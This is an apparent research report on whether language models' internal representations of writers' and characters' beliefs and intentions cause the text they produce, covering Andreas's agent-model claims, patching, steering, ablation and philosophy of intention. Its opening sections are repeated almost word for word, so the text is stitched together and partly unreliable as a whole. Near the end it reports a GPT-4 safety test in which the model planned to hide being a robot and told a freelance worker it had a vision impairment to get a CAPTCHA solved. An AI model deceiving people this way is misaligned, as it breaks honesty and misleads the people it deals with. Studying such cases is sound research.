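# Whether Language Models' Representations of Inferred Agent States Cause the Text They Generate

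## The claim, and how a model's inner states can be changed

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one), given everything that comes before it. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, nearly all written by people who had beliefs and wrote to get something they wanted. The model receives only the words, but these carry a lot of information about the people who wrote them and the characters they describe, and the model may pick some of it up. For example, it may form an internal pattern that tracks whether the writer of a product review liked the product, or where a character in a story thinks her keys are.

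It is a separate question whether such patterns cause the text the model goes on to produce, and another whether they do so in the way a person's intention shapes what they say. In this report, an *agent state* is whatever an agent (a writer, a character, a user, an AI assistant) believes, wants, feels, intends or tends to do. An *inferred agent state* is one that the model works out from the text so far. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, and a *representation* is a pattern in them that carries information about something and that later processing uses.

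*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) states the idea most clearly, in two claims. C1 is that models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. C2 is that these representations are causally linked to the model's predictions, and "thus bear the same relation to generated text" that an agent's state bears to what the agent says.

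C2, the claim at issue, has two halves joined by "thus", but the second half claims more than the first supports. Suppose a model has a pattern that tracks whether the writer is angry, and that altering the pattern changes the text. This would show a causal link. But the only change might be that the sentences get shorter, whatever the writer is supposed to be angry about. Nobody would then say that the pattern is related to the text as anger is related to an angry letter. How much more the second half requires depends on what one thinks an intention is, a question with its own philosophical literature and its own tests.

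C1 is easy to illustrate with a model's outputs. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that both would fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that Pat was wrong. The same model also wrote about a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always used to make it for them. The text is mostly grammatical, but no author with a coherent set of beliefs would write it, so Andreas considers the mistake a failure to model an author.

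He claims that a model that simulates an agent has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's motion planner has them.

We can learn something from behaviour like this without examining the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that an observer can predict how highly capable models will respond to new prompts by using a single hidden number, estimated from a model's outputs and interpreted as its degree of belief. But this result concerns how best to describe a model from the outside, and the beliefs are the model's own, whereas C1 and C2 concern the beliefs of a writer or character. C2 requires something inside the model that an experimenter can change.

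In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended the idea from earlier models to AI assistants, the form in which most people now use language models. In their view, training on documents leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They explicitly claim something close to C2, that representations of character traits are among the causes of the Assistant's behaviour. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains, and in particular whether anything besides the character directs it.

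### From beliefs and desires to words

In the belief-desire-intention model, which Andreas took from the philosopher Michael Bratman, the world is in one of many possible states. An agent has a belief B about which state it is in, which we can write as a probability for each state, and desires D, which we can write as a ranking of possible future states. From these the agent forms an intention I, a commitment to behave in a way that should bring about a desired state. The intention produces an action, the action changes the world, and the agent observes the result and updates B. Some intentions are communicative, meaning that the agent intends to give someone else information so that they will act in a way that suits the agent. The action produced by a communicative intention is an utterance, U.

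In a robot with a clearly organized architecture, an engineer could point to the part that stores B. An engineer can't simply do this with a neural network, so Andreas suggested distinguishing beliefs from desires by what they carry information about. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire carries none about the agent's observations but a lot about its actions.

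With these pieces he told a three-step story about where text comes from, in which "~" means "is a random draw from":

1. (B, D) ~ p_agent. The world supplies an agent with some beliefs and desires.
2. I ~ p_intention(· | B, D). The agent forms a communicative intention that fits those beliefs and desires.
3. U ~ p_utterance(· | I). The agent puts the intention into words.

A training set contains only the U's, not B, D or I, so training can't check a model's guesses about those three against their true values. Why would a model learn to infer them?

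Because the guess improves the prediction. We can split the probability of the next token according to who might be writing:

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(next | author, text so far) × p(author | text so far)

where the sum runs over the possible authors. The last factor is an inference about the author from the text. Nothing forces a model to compute it as a separate quantity, but a model that predicts well has to behave as if it had. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and a little knowledge of vegetables are enough to continue it. If the next word turns out to be "sentient", they no longer are. A plausible continuation now depends on what else a person believes who believes that about rutabagas, and there can't be many such people in the training data.

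Andreas acknowledged that this account is simplified. People's moods also affect what they write, some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and some is written by machines. Human authors have beliefs before they write, whereas a model starts with no commitment to any author, and each token it samples narrows down who the author could be. Andreas thought this made no difference to the later text, since in either case the earlier words constrain the later ones through a hypothetical author. That seems right for coherence, but sampling makes the model's "author" partly a product of chance, which isn't how we usually think of a person's intentions.

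### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

To show C1 and C2 in a setting small enough to check, Andreas invented an encyclopedia whose articles consist of simple propositions, such as that cats are mammals. A-type authors believe the propositions in a set A, B-type authors believe those in a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The three types are equally common, each article has one author, and authors write only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without bylines, and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state, here a vector of 512 numbers, from each token to the next.

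Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, the network generated documents in close to the same even split of author types as the training data. Of these documents, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the other 36% only an O-type author.

For C1, Andreas trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's hidden state at the fifth token, on articles it had not seen.

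Suppose, for simplicity, that each proposition is one token, and that A and B are the same size and don't overlap. If a reader sees one proposition from A, the author can't be B-type. An A-type author always draws from A and an O-type author does so half the time, so the odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of A-type. Each further proposition from A doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 1 after five in a row. A reader who keeps track of the author should then give a 98.5% probability to the next proposition also coming from A, while a reader who ignores authorship can only give 50%, and this difference illustrates the incentive for C1.

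By the same calculation, no probe could exceed about 98% accuracy after five propositions. An ideal reader would misjudge only the O-type authors who happened to stay on one side all five times, which is one in sixteen O-type articles, or about 2% of all articles. So on these assumptions, the hidden state contained practically everything the text had revealed about who was writing.

To test C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to its average representation of A-type articles, then had it generate text. The output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type the rest. None was B-type, compared with a third of the output without this change. Nobody had trained the network to be controlled this way.

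Because Andreas made the authors up, the truth about them is known. When he changed only the state, the text changed in the direction the state's content predicts, which is a real causal effect. But these authors have only beliefs, with no desires and no intention to convince anyone, so steps 1 and 2 of the generative story hardly apply. In this world, "the author believes A" and "this article is about the things in list A" are equivalent, so no experiment on the encyclopedia could distinguish a representation of belief from a representation of topic. Andreas also did not compare the A-type average with a control such as a random starting state of the same size. I think the experiment demonstrates what C2 means more than it gives evidence that C2 holds for any model people actually use. His evidence for real models came from other people's experiments on the sentiment of reviews, the state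 of objects in a story, and prompts that describe a truthful author. He described these as narrow slices of agent states.

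## The claim, and how a model's inner states can be changed

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text before it. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, nearly all written by people who had beliefs and wrote to get something they wanted. The model receives only the words, but words carry information about the people who wrote them and the characters they describe, and the model may pick some of it up. For example, it may form an internal pattern that tracks whether a reviewer liked a product, or where a character in a story thinks her keys are.

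An *agent state* is whatever an agent (a writer, a character, a user, an AI assistant) believes, wants, feels, intends or tends to do. An *inferred agent state* is one that the model works out from the text so far. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, and a *representation* is a pattern in them that carries information about something and that the model uses in later processing. Showing that a model represents inferred agent states does not show that these representations cause the text it goes on to produce, or that they cause it in the way a person's intention shapes what the person says.

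*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes two claims. C1 is that models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents who appear in it. C2 is that these representations are causally linked to the model's predictions, and "thus bear the same relation to generated text" that an agent's state bears to what the agent says.

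The "thus" in C2, the claim at issue, marks an inference from a causal link to a stronger conclusion, that the model's representation is related to the text as a writer's state is to what they write. Suppose a model has a pattern that tracks whether the writer is angry, and that changing the pattern changes the text. This shows a causal link. But perhaps the only change is that the sentences get shorter, whatever the anger is about. We wouldn't then say that the pattern is related to the text as anger is to an angry letter. The second half of C2 therefore requires more than the first half establishes. How much more depends on what an intention is, a question with its own philosophical literature and tests.

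A model's outputs can easily illustrate C1. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. In the version where Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. In the version where Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, and added that Pat was wrong. The same model also produced a narrator who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but whose mother always used to make it for them. No author with coherent beliefs would write that, and Andreas classed it as a failure to model an author in mostly grammatical text. His claim is modest, since he holds that a model simulating an agent has beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's motion planner has them.

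Researchers can learn from behaviour like this without examining the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that for highly capable models, a single hidden number estimated from a model's outputs lets an observer predict how it will respond to new prompts. They interpreted this number as a degree of belief. But their result concerns how best to describe a model from the outside, and the beliefs are the model's own, whereas C1 and C2 concern the beliefs of a writer or character. To test C2, an experimenter must be able to identify and change something inside the model.

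In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea from earlier models to AI assistants, the form in which most people now encounter language models. In their view, training on documents leaves a model able to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They explicitly state something close to C2, that representations of character traits are among the causes of the Assistant's behaviour. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains, and in particular whether the model has any sources of agency besides the character.

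### From beliefs and desires to words

In the belief-desire-intention model, which Andreas took from the philosopher Michael Bratman, the world is in one of many possible states. An agent has a belief B about which state that is, such as a probability for each one, and desires D, such as a ranking of possible future states. From B and D, the agent forms an intention I to act in a way that should bring about a desired state. The intention produces an action, the action changes the world, and the agent observes the result and updates B. Some intentions are communicative, meaning that the agent aims to give someone else information so that they will act in a way that suits the agent. The action that results from a communicative intention is an utterance, U.

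In a robot with a tidy architecture, an engineer could point to the part that stores B. Engineers can't do this with a neural network, so Andreas suggested telling beliefs and desires apart by what they carry information about. A belief carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, while a desire carries none about that but a lot about what the agent does.

With these pieces he told a three-step story about where text comes from, in which "~" means "is a random draw from":

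1. (B, D) ~ p_agent. The population supplies an agent with some beliefs and desires.
2. I ~ p_intention(· | B, D). The agent forms a communicative intention that fits those beliefs and desires.
3. U ~ p_utterance(· | I). The agent puts the intention into words.

A training set contains only the agents' utterances (U), not their beliefs (B), desires (D) or intentions (I). Since training never supplies the right answer about any of these states, why would a model form guesses about them?

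Because the guesses improve the prediction. The probability of the next token splits up according to who might be writing:

p(next | text so far) = Σ p(next | author, text so far) × p(author | text so far)

where the sum runs over the possible authors. The last factor is an inference about the author from the text. Nothing forces a model to compute it as a separate quantity, but a model that predicts well has to behave as if it had. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and a little knowledge of vegetables are enough to continue it. If the next word turns out to be "sentient", they no longer are. A plausible continuation now depends on what else a person believes who believes that about rutabagas, and there can't be many such people in the training data.

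Andreas acknowledged that this account is simplified. People's moods affect what they write, some text has no particular communicative intention behind it, and some is written by machines. Also, a human author has beliefs before writing, whereas a model starts with no commitment to any author, and each token it generates narrows down who the author could be. Andreas thought this difference didn't affect the later text, since in both cases the earlier words constrain the later ones through a hypothetical author. That seems right about coherence, but it means the model's "author" is partly a product of chance, which would be an odd thing to say about a person's intentions.

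### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas invented an encyclopedia to show C1 and C2 in a world small enough to check. Its articles state simple propositions, such as that cats are mammals. A-type authors believe the propositions in a set A, B-type authors believe those in a different set B, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. The three types are equally common, each article has one author, and authors write down only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without bylines, and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state, here a vector of 512 numbers, from each token to the next.

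Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, the network's documents were split among the three author types nearly as evenly as the training data. Of the documents it generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and the other 36% fitted only an O-type author.

For C1, Andreas trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The probe identified the type of author from the network's representation of the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on articles outside its training data.

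Suppose, for simplicity, that each proposition is one token, and that A and B are the same size and don't overlap. If a reader sees one proposition from A, the author can't be B-type. An A-type author always draws from A and an O-type author does so half the time, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of A-type. Each further proposition from A doubles the odds, so after five in total they are 32 to 1. A reader who keeps track of the author should then give a 98.5% probability that the next proposition also comes from A, while a reader who ignores authorship would give 50%. In this example, that improvement in prediction is the whole incentive for C1.

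The same calculation limits how accurate any probe can be. After five propositions, an ideal reader misjudges only the O-type authors who happened to stay on one side all five times. These account for one in sixteen O-type articles, or about 2% of all articles, so the limit is about 98%. On these assumptions, the network's representation held practically all the information in the text about who was writing.

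To test C2, Andreas averaged the network's representations over A-type articles, set the initial hidden state to that average, and had the network generate text. The output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type the rest. None of it was B-type, though B-type text had made up a third of the output without the intervention. Nobody had trained the network to respond to this kind of control.

The experiment's great advantage is that Andreas made up every author and so knew the truth about each one. It also shows a causal effect, because when he changed the state, the text changed in the direction that the state's content predicts. But these authors have only beliefs, so the desires and intentions in the three-step story play almost no role. In this world, "the author believes A" is equivalent to "this article draws on list A", so no experiment on the encyclopedia could distinguish a representation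 of belief from a representation of topic. Andreas also did not compare the A-type average with a control, such as a random starting state of the same size. The encyclopedia is better as a demonstration of what C2 means than as evidence that C2 holds for any model people actually use. For real models, he relied on other people's experiments on the sentiment of reviews, the state of objects in a story, and prompts that describe a truthful author, and he described their findings as narrow slices of agent states.

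Later work has strengthened the case for C1. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started from computational mechanics, which implies that an optimal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state of whatever generates the data. They call this set of probabilities a "belief state", meaning the predictor's belief, not that of an agent in a text. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on strings from artificial sources whose hidden states they knew, and found that a linear formula could recover the probabilities from the activations. In one source, several belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, so the network could have merged them without predicting the next token any worse, but it represented them separately. Distances between the network's representations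 matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31).

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used training text closer to prose than strings from an artificial source are. A language model wrote 400,000 ordinary-looking documents while a hidden variable with eight possible values and no psychological meaning influenced its word choice. A small transformer trained from scratch on these documents learned to track the variable. A linear readout of its best layer gave the correct current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

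A network can also infer an author's type only if the authors in its training data fall into types. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) used training data from artificial agents who answered problems with several operators. When some agents were truthful on every operator and others were not, the model continued a truthful agent's answers truthfully even on an operator it had not seen that agent use. When each agent was truthful on only some operators, the model did not generalise in this way, although the training data still contained the true answers.

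All of this is about what a network has worked out, and C2 does not follow from it. For example, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examines how a source's authority affects which source a model relies on. Padding the prompt with redundant sentences shrank the effect of authority on the model's choices from 0.454 to 0.120 for facts about countries, and from 0.492 to 0.065 for facts about states. The activations still contained information about authority, since a direction the researchers had found with one kind of fact separated high from low authority almost perfectly on the other kind. Yet intervening with that direction moved the model's choices by at most 0.038. Finding out whether a representation affects the output therefore requires changing the representation and observing what the model produces.

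### What there is to change inside a transformer

An LSTM has one hidden state at a time, so Andreas had an obvious place to intervene. A transformer has thousands of candidates.

It begins by turning each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this process that most researchers now work with. Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A layer never replaces this vector. It takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back in:

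x(next layer) = x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the feed-forward block)

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so that output stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An experimenter can change the stream in the same way, by adding a vector of her own.

*Attention heads* are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Each layer has many heads running in parallel. A head at the current token assigns weights to this token and the earlier ones, collects information from the positions with high weight, and adds it to the residual stream at its own position. The head computes the weights separately from the information it copies, so a researcher can study or alter either one alone. If a story mentions on its first page that Pat is a physicist, attention heads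 carry that fact to the position where the model predicts Pat's next remark.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are considered, their probabilities depend only on the difference d between their logits, and the token with the higher logit has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

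### Patching, steering and ablation

The three standard interventions are variations on a single operation, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the general case as

ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

F is a number that summarises the output, such as a logit. The experimenter runs the model once normally and once with the activation o set to the value õ. ΔF is the difference in F between the two runs. If ΔF is large, o is a causal mediator, an internal variable through which the input affects the output. The interventions differ in where õ comes from.

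In *activation patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, õ comes from another text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source) and saves its activations. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the destination), overwrites the activation at one chosen place in the model with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for other places in the model. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the language of the prompt rather than the landmark. For an agent state, the two prompts should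 differ in what some agent believes or wants, and ideally in nothing else. Patching activations from a prompt that produces a behaviour into a prompt that doesn't produce it tests whether those activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs them.

To say how far the output has moved, researchers mostly use a difference between logits. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, define the score of a patch as

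score = (rival − favoured, after patching) − (rival − favoured, before patching)

where "favoured" is the logit of the destination prompt's correct answer and "rival" is the logit of the answer that the patch ought to produce if the hypothesis about it is right.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two stories about Pat each end with a question about which object lands first. The destination is the story in which Pat is a physicist, so the favoured answer is "neither" and the rival is "ball". Before patching, "neither" has a logit of 12 and "ball" has 9. The experimenter copies in one activation from the story in which Pat has never seen the demonstration, and the logits become 10.5 for "neither" and 11 for "ball". The score is (11 − 10.5) − (9 − 12) = 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Counting only these two answers, the probability of "ball" rises from about 5% to 62%.

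Logit differences are easier to compare than probabilities because the same change in logits can have a large or small effect on probability, depending on the starting point. If "ball" had begun 10 logits behind, a score of 3.5 would have left its probability under 0.2%, and the patch would look useless even though it had changed the logits just as much. Logit differences are also the more natural unit because a transformer's components add to the residual stream and so, roughly, to logit differences. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that simply damages the model will lower the favoured answer's logit and so get a positive score. In the example, "ball" gained 2 and "neither" lost 1.5, so more than half of the score comes from support for the new answer. Had "ball" stayed at 9 while "neither" fell to 8.5, the score would still be 3.5, but it would be much less impressive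 because none of it would come from support for "ball".

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the direction of the push, and a is a number that sets its strength, with a negative a reversing the direction. The usual v is a difference of means: collect texts that show some property and texts that show its opposite, average the activations over each group, and subtract. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) described this method using pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the letter of the answer that shows the desired behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. Unlike a patch, a steering vector isn't tied to one pair of texts, so an experimenter can apply it to any prompt and let the model write at length. But v contains every average difference between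 the two groups of texts. If the angry examples also happen to be shorter, v will be partly a vector for short text. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing among the common unintended differences.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of what steering does that fits the encyclopedia rather well. Think of the model as weighing whether some concept applies, for example whether the speaker has a certain kind of personality. By Bayes' rule,

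log odds given the text = log odds before any text + evidence from the text

On their account, a longer prompt adds evidence, while steering shifts the starting odds. The two effects add up, so steering can substitute for a certain amount of text. When Andreas started his LSTM from the A-type average, it began with the sort of confidence about its author that it would otherwise have built up over a series of propositions.

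*Ablation* takes something away. The crude version sets the output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero. A gentler version sets it to its average over many texts, which removes what is special about the present text but keeps the component's usual contribution. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) uses both, and also a finer version that removes a single direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. For a direction w of length 1, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) gives the formula

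h' = h − α(w·h)w

in which w·h measures how far h extends along w, and α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), complete removal leaves (0, 4). If the model's text then loses some feature, the model was relying on that direction for it. The usual comparison is to remove random directions instead and check that the feature survives. This is a rather easy test to pass: in a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for under 2% of the vector's length, so removing it hardly disturbs anything.

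## What it would mean for an inner state to act as an intention does

Patching, steering and ablation can each show that an inner state affects a model's text. C2 requires more, since it likens the state to what a speaker believes, wants and intends. Suppose an experimenter makes a steering vector for sadness from sad and cheerful stories, and adds it while the model continues a story that begins "When the train left, Ines". The vector leads the model to write that she stood on the platform and cried.

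The vector might have done this only by raising the logits of words like "tears", "alone" and "grey". If so, it will raise them in a recipe for lentil soup as much as in a farewell. Or later layers might use the vector as information that Ines is grieving, in which case it affects the text because of what it represents. Ines might then turn down an invitation in the next paragraph, or set the table for two out of habit, in sentences without sad words.

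Even then, the vector needn't work as an intention does. A grieving woman may write sad letters while trying to make them cheerful. The content of her grief shapes the letters, but she doesn't intend them to be sad. A happy person who does intend to write a sad letter picks a sad ending, crosses out a joke that slipped in, and stops when the letter is sad enough. There are therefore three claims, each stronger than the last: that an inner state affects a text, that it does so because of what it represents, and that it plays the part an intention plays in a speaker. Evidence for a weaker claim here is not evidence for a stronger one.

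### What counts as a cause

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle doesn't cause storms, however well it predicts them. The intervention must set X independently of X's usual causes and can affect Y only through X. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines interventions formally. In its models, a function computes each variable from its direct causes, and an intervention replaces the chosen variable's function and leaves the others unchanged.

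Transformers suit this account unusually well, because an experimenter can overwrite any activation and let the rest of the model run. The condition about bypassing X is harder to meet, because a steering vector can include differences other than the intended one, and any of them could cause the effect.

An inner state that mediates a prompt's effect on the text may carry only part of that effect. Let t₀ and t₁ be two prompts, M(t) the value the state takes on prompt t, and Y(t, m) the output when the prompt is t and the experimenter sets the state to m. Then

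total effect = Y(t₁, M(t₁)) − Y(t₀, M(t₀))

indirect effect = Y(t₀, M(t₁)) − Y(t₀, M(t₀))

Patching measures the indirect effect. In the invented example of Pat and the vacuum chamber, the patch moved the logit difference between "ball" and "neither" from −3 to 0.5, an indirect effect of 3.5. Suppose the unpatched story about the inexperienced Pat gives a difference of 4. The total effect is then 7, and the patched state accounts for half of it. The other half may pass through other paths in the model, or may appear only when this state and another change together.

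### How content can make a difference

An interventionist can establish that a state is a cause and measure how much of an effect passes through it. Whether the state's content contributes to that effect is a further question. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken just the same if they had meant something else.

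Dretske also distinguished carrying information from representing. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the distinction with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though no system uses them. A state is a representation only if some system's operations are sensitive to what the state is about. In Dretske's account, this sensitivity comes from learning, which gives a state control over some behaviour because the state indicates something useful. What the state indicates then helps explain its effects.

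This fits trained networks fairly well. Training strengthens the route from an activation to the output when the information in the activation improves prediction. If an activation tracks grief and later layers came to use it for that reason, its content helps explain its effect. But in the training data grief appears alongside sad words, slow sentences and funerals, and training may have strengthened the route because the activation tracked one of these instead.

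In real models, the representation that causes a behaviour can differ from the one that encodes the relevant content more stably. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied prompts that show a model a few instances of a relation, such as pairs of opposites, and ask it for another. Adding up the outputs of a few attention heads gives a "function vector" that causes the model to perform the task. But for the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. The relation was represented more stably in components other than those that drove performance. An experimenter who found both representations might easily credit the behaviour to the wrong one.

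### Reasons, plans and messages

Someone may have a reason to leave a party early, such as disliking the host, but leave only because the babysitter phoned. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that people act for a reason, rather than merely having one, when the relevant belief and desire cause the action.

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson showed that being caused by a belief and a desire isn't enough to make an action intentional. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that he could be if he loosened his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the very thing they gave him a reason to do, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*.

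The same could happen in a model. Suppose a vector represents a character's wish to end a conversation. If the vector is amplified enough, it may disrupt the computation so badly that the model stops writing, which ends the conversation as the character wished, but only by accident. Davidson doubted that anyone could define in general the right kind of causal route from intention to action, but a common partial answer is that the action must be sensitive to the details of the intention. If the climber had intended to lower his partner gently, his nerves would still have made him drop the man. This is a reason to distrust any single match between a state and a text, and to check whether the text changes with the state's content across many cases.

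Michael Bratman, whose belief-desire-intention model Andreas adopted, argued that an intention is not just a strong desire. A person can want to spend the evening at a concert and also want to spend it at home, but can't sensibly intend both. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the computer scientists' version, in which an intention is "choice with commitment". An intention leads a person to look for a means of achieving it, rule out conflicting intentions, and track whether the attempt is succeeding. A novelist who intends to reveal the murderer in the last chapter has to plant clues, can't kill the only witness in chapter two, and goes back to add a clue if the earlier chapters don't set up the ending. She can expect side effects, such as annoying some readers, without intending them.

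Commitment is the property of intentions that models seem least likely to have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that a human commitment restricts further deliberation, sometimes causing the person to miss a better option, and expresses doubt that anything comparable happens when chatbots select outputs. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe how the philosopher Iwan Williams compared two kinds of internal representation with five properties of intentions. He found that the representations plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent, can concern outcomes at least ten tokens away, and can have abstract content that the model could satisfy in several ways. They matched intentions less well on commitment and on fitting into a system of plans, partly because alternatives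 the model hadn't chosen continued to influence what it wrote.

Friedman and Duede object that people also keep a Plan B in mind and let it affect how they carry out Plan A. That is true, but it supports attributing an intention to the model only if the alternative influences the text as a fallback, because an alternative could have the same influence in a system that had not settled on a plan.

Intentions to communicate are more complicated. According to Paul Grice, a speaker who means something by an utterance intends the audience to respond in a certain way, to recognise this intention, and to respond partly because they recognise it. If I show a man a photograph of his wife with her lover, it will convince him of the affair whatever he thinks my intentions are, but a drawing of the same scene will convince him only if he thinks I'm telling him something. Andreas cited Grice, but his definition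 requires only that the speaker represents information that will get someone else to act. A model could satisfy it without representing anything about whether the audience recognises the speaker's intention.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds a limited analogue of communicative intention in a safety test of GPT-4. The model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. In its written reasoning, the model said it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The lie fits the written plan, but the transcript can't show whether the plan caused it.

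### Criteria proposed for models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas like Dretske's into conditions that experimenters can apply. A pattern of activations represents a property Z, for a system performing some task, if

1. the activations carry information about Z (*information*);
2. the system uses that information to perform the task (*use*);
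3. the activation for a given input could, at least in principle, be wrong about Z (*misrepresentation*).

In a made-up example, the model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the word is a noun, and later layers then process the word as a verb. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

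Not everyone accepts the third. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because, it argues, representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) consider it redundant for their purposes, since anything that represents truth can get a truth value wrong. It is still useful in practice, because researchers can use a patch to make a model misrepresent something deliberately. If they make the model represent Ines as relieved when she isn't, its text should contain the errors that would follow from that mistake.

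Herrmann and Levinstein asked when a model's internal state should be treated as a belief. They proposed four requirements, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the state should mostly be correct where the model ought to know the answer. A state can easily meet this standard for the wrong reason. In earlier work, they tested probes other researchers had trained to detect truth. On common facts, adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *Coherence* means that the state should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is rephrased, so it should be the same for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence alone is also too weak, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent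 as one that tracks what is true. *Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. They justify this requirement partly because it is convenient for researchers, and they expect its form to change as methods improve.

The last requirement, *use*, is that the model should rely on the state to produce its output, as an agent relies on a belief to act. In their example, a model says to take an umbrella in the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. They admit that use is hard to test in general, because a belief doesn't determine an action by itself. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with truer beliefs, but they would produce different text.

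These requirements concern what a model itself represents as true, so they need adjusting for inferred agent states. A good representation of a character's belief should be accurate about the character, so if she is mistaken about where her keys are, it should encode where she thinks they are.

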